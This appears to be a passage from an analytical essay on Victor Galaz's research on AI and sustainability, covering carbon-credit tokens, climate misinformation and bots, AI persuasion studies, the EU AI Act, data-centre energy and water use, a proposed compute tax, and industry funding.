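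The technology has become harder to understand since they wrote. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes a new book by the sociologist Christian Borch, *Trading Beyond Understanding*, which draws on more than 200 interviews. Borch studied machine-learning systems that learn from markets and trade semi-independently. Even their designers find these systems increasingly opaque. They fit Galaz's idea of a dark machine better than the older software did.

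The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Superconnected, complex and ultrafast* (2017) sums up the responses that Galaz and Pierre found among policymakers as more transparency, slower trading and looser connections between markets. All have caused intense disputes, which isn't surprising, since many of these traders' businesses depend on speed.

### Old carbon credits on a blockchain

*Dark Machines* has a chapter on cryptocurrency, and carbon offsets are a good test of that industry's environmental promises. A carbon credit is meant to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. The credit helps the climate only if the project wouldn't have gone ahead without the money from credits. In 2021 a service called Toucan began turning credits from Verra, a large conventional registry, into tokens that people could trade on a blockchain. Supporters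 hoped that new buyers would use up the cheapest credits, raise prices and so encourage better projects.

Badgley and Cullenward (2022), in *Zombies on the blockchain*, examined the first 21.6 million credits. About 28% came from what they call "zombie" projects, where demand from Toucan was reviving unwanted credits. These projects had either gone two years without anyone publicly using a credit before Toucan, or owed more than 95% of their recorded use to it. One hydropower plant in China had been running since 2006, but nobody had used any of its credits until December 2021. Toucan then took over two million of them.

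Traders did this because Toucan's tokens first sold for $5 to $8, while renewable energy credits had been selling for $1 to $2 each in mid-2021. Since the software accepted any credit that met its broad rules, traders could bring in the cheapest ones. Badgley and Cullenward found that 99.9% of the credits would have been ineligible for the international aviation industry's offset scheme, which excludes older projects. Age is only a rough guide to quality, so this doesn't prove that nearly all the credits were worthless.

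The case didn't involve AI, but it supports Galaz's doubts about technical fixes, because automatic rules made an existing weakness in the carbon market worse. It doesn't support his worry about opacity, since Badgley and Cullenward could trace the credits through public transactions. They call this transparency an improvement on conventional registries.

### How false climate claims could spread

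The false White House report affected markets because trading software reacted to it, but Galaz's work on misinformation is mainly about how people react. In *AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation*, a research brief for the 2023 Nobel Prize Summit, Galaz, Metzler and colleagues returned to the risk that the 2021 article had left out. They distinguish misinformation, which is false by mistake, from disinformation, which is false or misleading on purpose.

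Their argument begins with how easily AI can produce misinformation. When they asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for a tweet denying climate change in response to the Australian bushfires, it produced one in seconds. A user could also supply examples and have the model copy the style of a particular political group. Bot-detection software often looks for identical messages, so a model can evade it by wording each one differently. By April 2023, the organisation NewsGuard had found 49 apparently AI-generated websites made to look like news outlets.

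Recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, then help spread some of this material. Platforms design them to keep people engaged, and posts that make people angry or afraid tend to get more reactions. Suppose two posts about a wind farm each reach 1,000 people. A dry correction gets 10 comments, and a false story about poisoned wells gets 100. A system that ranks posts by comments will show the false story to many more people, even if half the commenters call it nonsense. Bots, automated accounts that pose as people, can add more reactions.

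Finally, what people see can affect what they do together. Climate policy needs broad, lasting support, and the brief warns that polarisation and distrust of science "could undermine" it. Americans also systematically underestimate how many fellow citizens support ambitious climate policies, which the brief attributes partly to biased and incorrect media reports. Metzler adds that social media makes extreme opinions more visible than moderate ones. Someone who wrongly thinks that few others support a carbon tax may not bother to campaign for it.

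There is evidence for each step, but less for the later ones. To show that platforms can change behaviour, Galaz and his co-authors cite a Facebook experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 American elections. They write that a message about close friends who had voted made people 2.08% more likely to vote. In the original study, by Robert Bond and colleagues, that figure is for clicking an "I Voted" button, and turnout rose by only about 0.4 percentage points. An effect that small can matter in a close election, but raising turnout slightly is very different from changing what people think about the climate.

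The brief's most detailed example is the #yes2meat campaign against the "planetary health diet", a diet with less meat and dairy that scientists published in 2019. The diet's opponents reached 26 million people on Twitter, compared with 25 million for the academics and others promoting the science, although the opponents had far fewer followers. Most of the accounts belonged to real people. Galaz and Stefan Daume think the platform's amplification probably helped. The example supports their argument about recommender systems, but it also shows that a campaign can reach many people without relying on bots or language models.

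### What bots did during the Australian bushfires

In *Automated framing of climate change*, Daume, Galaz and Bjersér (2023) tested the part of the argument about bots. They identified the different ways users talked about climate change in more than a million tweets about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires, and examined how much bots amplified each one.

Climate denial made up a small share of the conversation and got little amplification. Bots spread messages both for and against climate action, and gave a bigger boost to messages that appealed to emotions such as sympathy or humour. Surprisingly, tweets about bots spreading climate denial got more amplification than the denial that bots actually spread.

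*Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022) studied a Twitter argument over claims that arson was to blame for the fires. Five accounts that the paper classes as bots posted 81 tweets in 18 days. Three of them supported the arson story and posted 73 of those tweets, 59 of which came from a single account. The three averaged about 18,500 followers each, so their reach wasn't trivial, but the operation was very small.

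Neither study shows whether anyone changed their mind. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* comes closer, using data on the Extinction Rebellion climate protests of 2019 to compare people who had interacted with bots with similar people who hadn't. Those who had interacted with bots became more negative in their later posts, especially if they had started out favourable or neutral towards the activists. But activists remained as engaged as before. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is one of the few tests of the brief's last step.

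In *Mapping the automation of Twitter communications on climate change, sustainability, and environmental crises*, Daume, Bjersér and Galaz (2023) reviewed the research and found no common way of measuring what bots do. They write that this contributes to "simplistic causal claims" about bots' effect on public opinion. All the tweets in these case studies date from before ChatGPT, and bots that use a modern language model could be more convincing and harder to detect.

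### Whether AI changes people's minds

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. In their view, more false content won't have much effect, because there is already plenty of it and most people see little. A small group consumes most of it because they want to. Better fakes won't help much when crude ones already work for that audience, and there is little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them far more persuasive.

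This is a strong objection to the first step of the brief's argument. If demand sets the limit, making falsehoods easier to produce would add few readers. The objection to the second step is weaker, since a recommender system can show people posts they never looked for. The brief also concedes part of the point. It cites one experiment in which AI-written messages were as persuasive as human ones and another that found no evidence that AI-written texts shifted people's policy views, and it says it is "too early to assess" whether AI will allow large-scale persuasion.

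Later evidence has made AI look more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, while tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered less. Galaz's concern that people can target AI content by age or ideology therefore looks less serious than the general persuasiveness of a well-trained model. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is much closer to what he fears.

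People in an experiment have agreed to talk to the model, whereas most people come across misinformation while scrolling. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues looked outside the laboratory, at a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore made propaganda easier to produce without making it less persuasive, though the study doesn't show that the extra articles changed public opinion.

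Galaz's statements fit this evidence fairly well. In 2025 he told Cities 1.5 that big effects on public opinion weren't yet visible. In August of that year he told the Beijer Institute that generative AI was contributing to the spread of false climate information. The two statements are compatible, because a false claim can spread widely without convincing many people.

He also told Miller that it would be "just impossible" to limit misinformation without using AI, although he doesn't think technology can solve what he sees as a social and political problem. AI can help find false claims, and it may help answer them. Kaiping Chen and colleagues (2024) had more than 3,000 people talk to GPT-3 about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. Those who were least supportive of action on climate change at first moved further towards supporting it than other people did, though they also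 had more room to move. They were also less satisfied with the conversation, so they may be the least likely to start another.

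## What Galaz proposes for governing AI

Galaz thinks most rules for AI focus on the wrong kind of harm. In their 2021 discussion paper, Galaz and colleagues noted that organisations had published more than 200 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, few of them about sustainability and most of them hard to enforce. Technical standards covered how companies should manage known risks inside their own organisations. Proposed laws mostly protected individuals, as product safety law does. Hardly any of these rules dealt with harm that spreads between farms, suppliers and ecosystems.

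The researchers called for a mix of binding law and self-regulation that could change along with ecosystems and technology. They warned that environmental regulators are often too weak to make up for poor rules on AI.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the law has changed a good deal since Galaz and his co-authors made this complaint. The version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the July 2026 changes. It lists environmental protection among the act's aims and counts serious environmental harm as a "serious incident", even if an AI system causes it indirectly. But the definition begins with "an incident or malfunctioning", so it may not cover sound advice from an AI system that leads many farms to plant the same variety of maize.

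The act also uses the term "systemic risk", but much more narrowly than Galaz does. It means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can do many kinds of task. The act's rules on systemic risk wouldn't apply to a fairly simple irrigation program, even though it could set off a cascading failure across 400 farms.

A code of practice helps companies comply with these rules. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Environmental harm appears only in a broader list of risks to consider. Hacker and colleagues argue that it should still count as a systemic risk under the act, because the most advanced models use a disproportionate amount of energy and water. But they aren't sure companies will treat it as one. Their argument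 also concerns AI's own footprint, so it would do little for the farms.

The act is more specific about energy. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, companies that provide general-purpose models must document how much energy the models consume. If they don't know, they can estimate it from the computing they used. The European Commission has asked for standards on saving energy, but the standards bodies haven't delivered them, so there are no detailed requirements yet. The act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct, but none of these provisions limits how much energy a model may use.

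Le Goff (2026), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, adds that the documentation rules focus on development and largely neglect inference, the running of a finished model for its users. Inference often accounts for a large share of a system's energy use. This gap may close, since the Commission has asked for views on measuring energy use at both stages and is considering an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

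Even some protections for individuals have yet to take effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for rules on high-risk systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, 16 months later than planned. The 2021 complaint needs updating, because European law now has some provisions on both energy and systemic risk, but it remains largely correct about the cascades that worried Galaz and his co-authors.

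### AI's own energy and water use

The Bundesnetzagentur cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The IEA expects their demand to double by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store email or process bank payments. Galaz told Miller on Cities 1.5 that the digital sector's emissions stayed roughly flat for a long time while it handled more and more information, but that generative AI is now pushing them up.

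Many data centres use water to cool their servers, and the power stations that supply them often need water too. A data centre that cools its servers with air can still depend on a river many miles away. In the risk chapter of *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, Segun, Galaz and Schewenius warn that AI is likely to increase water use in many places, including some that are already short of water. They also mention electronic waste, such as discarded processors and servers, which can release lead, mercury and cadmium.

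The EU is starting to regulate data centres themselves. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme covering energy and water use at data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity (*EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The first labels should appear in 2027. The Commission plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of that year, after a consultation on minimum standards (Nordqvist, *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*, 2026).

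However, a data centre's efficiency rating can improve while its electricity use rises. A common measure, power usage effectiveness, divides a data centre's total electricity use by the amount that reaches its computers. If the computers draw 10 megawatts and cooling and other equipment draw 4, the score is 1.4. If the owner triples the computing to 30 megawatts and installs better cooling, so that cooling and other equipment draw 6, the score improves to 1.2, but total use rises from 14 megawatts to 36. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI*, call this kind of problem the "efficiency paradox". They argue that data centres can achieve good scores in ways that harm the energy supply and people's access to water.

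### Planetary responsible AI

Galaz's standard of planetary responsible AI adds climate and environmental effects to the usual demands on AI. His example is ClimateIQ, a project by his colleague Timon McPhearson in New York. It adds deep learning to the conventional physics models that researchers use to map the city's climate risks. This makes the calculations much faster, so a city can prepare for many more scenarios.

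Galaz gives no rule for weighing extra energy use against a project's benefits. In this example, if deep learning cut the computing for each scenario to a hundredth and the city ran a thousand times as many scenarios, total computing would rise tenfold. That might well be worth it if better maps saved lives in a flood, but two people could apply his standard to the same project and disagree about whether it passes. The standard is therefore more useful as a list of things to check before building a system.

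### Algorithmic resistance

Algorithmic resistance is social pressure against the way companies and governments use digital technology. Others coined the term, and Galaz has added an environmental side to it. He thinks most "AI for Good" projects are worthwhile but don't redirect resources, shift political influence or change social norms. Those changes require people to challenge the businesses and institutions that benefit from the current arrangement, and he doesn't expect this to happen in places "dominated by big tech".

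He counts protests against data centres in Chile, Uruguay and the Netherlands as resistance of this kind. The protesters ask whether anyone needs another data centre, who benefits from it and who loses. Unlike a rating scheme, protests can stop a project altogether. But a company that loses a site in one town may build in another where people are less organised, so a victory may protect the local water supply without reducing the industry's total emissions.

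Galaz's other example is Synthetic Messenger, an art project by Tega Brain. A network of bots searched for online articles about climate change and clicked on the ads beside them, millions of times by his account. The clicks were meant to make climate reporting look more profitable, so that publishers would produce more of it. Galaz called it an "intriguing guerilla type of tactic" and said he didn't know whether it would work on a large scale.

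As art, the project shows people how advertising money shapes the news, but it would make a poor policy. Advertisers would be paying for clicks by machines, and could refuse to pay or avoid climate articles altogether once they noticed. Bots that choose articles by topic could also send advertising money to articles that deny climate change. And the project used a hidden network of automated accounts to influence the media, which is close to what Galaz criticises when others do it.

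### A tax on computing, water and carbon

When Miller asked for one change that would better protect people and the planet, Galaz proposed taxing companies according to how much computing, water and carbon their AI uses. The money would go to projects that promote planetary responsible AI. He compared the idea to the Tobin tax, a small charge on financial transactions that the economist James Tobin proposed in the 1970s to slow down currency speculation. Many later supporters of the Tobin tax wanted it mainly for the revenue. Galaz wants his tax both to fund better uses of AI and to change the incentives of companies and governments.

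He didn't give Miller a rate, so the $5 per megawatt-hour used here is invented. According to the IEA, the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 485 million megawatt-hours. The tax would raise:

485 million megawatt-hours × $5 ≈ $2.4 billion a year

A tax on AI alone would raise less, because this figure covers all uses of data centres. But the figure leaves out the charges on water and carbon.

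That money could pay for a lot of research, but the tax would hardly discourage anyone. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $4.4 million. If it buys electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour, the tax would raise its power bill by about 6%. The rate would have to be much higher to change what companies build, and that would make the objections to the tax more serious.

One problem is that companies could move. They can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, since its users don't need to be nearby. Few would relocate to save $4.4 million a year, but at $50 per megawatt-hour the saving would be $44 million. If they moved to a country that burns more coal, emissions could even rise. Governments could reduce this problem by taxing companies where they sell their services, but would then need reliable figures from data centres abroad.

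Those figures are hard to get. An electricity meter can measure what a data centre uses, but it can't separate AI from other work on the same servers. Governments would also have to decide whether to count the water used at power stations, and whether a company can offset its carbon emissions by buying renewable energy certificates. *VERA* (2026), a paper about a tool for checking AI systems against the AI Act, points out that an organisation using someone else's open model may be unable to tell how much energy went into it. A tax on data centres' total electricity use would be much easier to run, but it would also apply to other uses, such as storing hospital records and family photographs.

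A tax on each calculation would charge a company with efficient chips as much as one with wasteful chips. A tax on electricity would let companies lower their bills by saving energy. It would also slightly weaken the rebound effect by keeping the price of computing higher. But if the cost of a task halves, a fixed $5 charge won't stop people from doing many more tasks, and the tax would then raise more money because electricity use had grown.

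The tax also fits Galaz's own argument poorly. He thinks the worst environmental harm may come from what people do with AI, such as extracting more oil. An oil company that used 1,000 megawatt-hours to analyse a new field would pay $5,000, however much oil it found. A university would pay the same for a climate model that used as much electricity, though Galaz's fund might give the money back. To reduce the harm from the oil, governments would have to tax or restrict the oil itself, or regulate particular uses of AI.

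### The Earth alignment principle

*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Sustainability, proposes that people should develop, deploy and use AI "to promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue goals that benefit people. The Earth alignment principle does cover particular uses of AI. It goes further than "do no harm" because it includes actively using AI for sustainability as well as limiting the damage.

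Galaz is one of the article's eleven authors. Four others conceived and wrote it, and he contributed to its revision and review. He has since promoted the idea, saying in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* that without clear direction, AI will "continue to erode climate ambitions, social trust and the fabric of life". His claim is stronger than the evidence on misinformation supports, since researchers haven't yet shown that AI has had a large effect on public opinion about the climate.

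AI can be more or less aligned with the Earth in this sense. Strong alignment has three criteria, which apply from a system's development through to its use:

1. It should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it.
2. People should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and AI should not concentrate power.
3. AI should support social cohesion, trust and access to reliable information.

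Gaffney and his co-authors want governments and bodies such as the United Nations to consider labelling an AI system "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if it could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. They borrow these labels from the AI Act, which bans unacceptable uses and puts extra duties on high-risk ones. They name fossil fuel extraction and targeted advertising as harmful uses but don't say which label either should get. Deciding would be difficult because no single oilfield destabilises the climate, so a regulator would have to judge each system by its share of a global problem. They give no threshold for that share.

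They also want mandatory environmental reporting to cover companies' business models and effects on society as well as their electricity and water use. This would fill a gap in the AI Act. For example, a cloud company might have to report how much of its AI income comes from oil producers, which would help researchers test one of Galaz's main claims.

### How anyone would measure social cohesion

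The third criterion is the hardest to apply. Gaffney and colleagues suggest measuring people's access to reliable information and checking platforms for misinformation and manipulation. But those are possible causes of distrust, and a country can have accurate news and still be bitterly divided. Researchers could measure trust more directly by asking people whether they think most others can be trusted, but a recession or a political scandal may change the answers.

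To isolate the effect of AI, a platform could change its recommender system in 50 cities chosen at random from 100 similar ones. If trust fell from 60% to 57% in those cities but only to 59% in the others, the new system would have lowered it by about two percentage points. This would be a useful test of one product, but it would miss effects that spread between cities through friends and national news. Regulators would also need the platform's cooperation or a law requiring it.

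More cohesion isn't always better, either. People who protest against a data centre may divide their town, and a government could use the cohesion criterion as an excuse to silence them. Algorithmic resistance might then fail the test for Earth alignment, though Galaz supports both ideas. Regulators could avoid this by judging whether a system deceives people or hides information from them, and keeping cohesion as a broad aim.

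### What *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* recommends

*AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, which Galaz edited with Maria Schewenius, addresses the positive side of his standard. It assesses AI as a research method in eight areas: connected shocks, the Earth system, oceans, freshwater, nature's benefits to people, cities, science communication and collective decisions. Galaz and his colleagues began with a workshop in January 2025 and used AI to help with their literature review.

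They also asked the report's authors to rate each area from 1 to 5 on its data, the performance of its AI models, and how easily people outside universities could use the tools. Between 15 and 23 people rated each area. Research on the Earth system scored fairly well for data and models but poorly for access, while collective decisions came last for both data and models. Galaz and his co-authors advise caution in interpreting the ratings, because only the report's authors took part and their scores varied widely.

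The risks they list include AI's environmental footprint, biased algorithms, false statements from language models, and a lack of data from poorer countries. They want governments to require transparency from companies, set water standards for cooling, make manufacturers responsible for electronic waste, and insist on renewable energy. Their proposals don't include Galaz's tax. They conclude that responsible uses of AI in sustainability research are "an urgent necessity".

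The review gives better evidence that AI is useful in this research than that it is urgently needed. Thousands of papers show that the field is active, and some of the methods clearly work. To show that the need is urgent, the authors would have to compare AI with other ways of spending the same money, such as more weather stations in Africa or better enforcement of laws against deforestation. In some areas the main obstacle may be politics, and the authors accept that good modelling doesn't guarantee good decisions.

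The report's positive view doesn't contradict the book, since the report is about research and the book is mostly about the industry. Galaz and his co-authors also write in the report that growing investment in AI won't by itself produce the breakthroughs sustainability research needs, which is close to the book's argument about incentives. The two are harder to reconcile on who should bring about change. In the book, Galaz looks to resistance from outside the technology companies, whereas he and his co-authors use the report to ask those companies to invest more in sustainability.

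### Galaz's funding from Google

Google DeepMind gave money for the report, and Google.org gave additional support through ClimateIQ, the project Galaz praised to Miller as planetary responsible. In that answer he called McPhearson a colleague but didn't mention Google.org, though podcast guests don't normally list funders. In the report he discloses money from Google.org, a Wallenberg foundation and the Beijer Institute, as well as consulting work for the companies Klarna and Milkywire. In the Earth alignment article he discloses part-time funding from Google.org and past funding from Google DeepMind. Amy Luers, one of that article's lead writers, works for Microsoft.

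Google DeepMind's two authors, Drew Purves and Claudia van der Salm, helped write the chapter on AI methods. That chapter describes the company's use of AI to save energy in its data centres as a "notable real-world success". Van der Salm also worked with Galaz and others on the summary, conclusions and recommendations, the parts of the report that most readers will see, and a third DeepMind employee helped review the final version.

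Even so, most of the authors work at universities and research institutes, and several of their recommendations would cost technology companies money. Galaz has also kept criticising the industry, telling Miller in 2025 that it leaves others to deal with the harm it causes, much as fossil fuel companies have done for decades. But funding can influence which questions researchers ask as well as how they answer them, and an AI company has good reason to support a report about the potential of AI in research. Researchers without industry funding could check the result by rating the same eight areas and comparing AI with other uses of the money.
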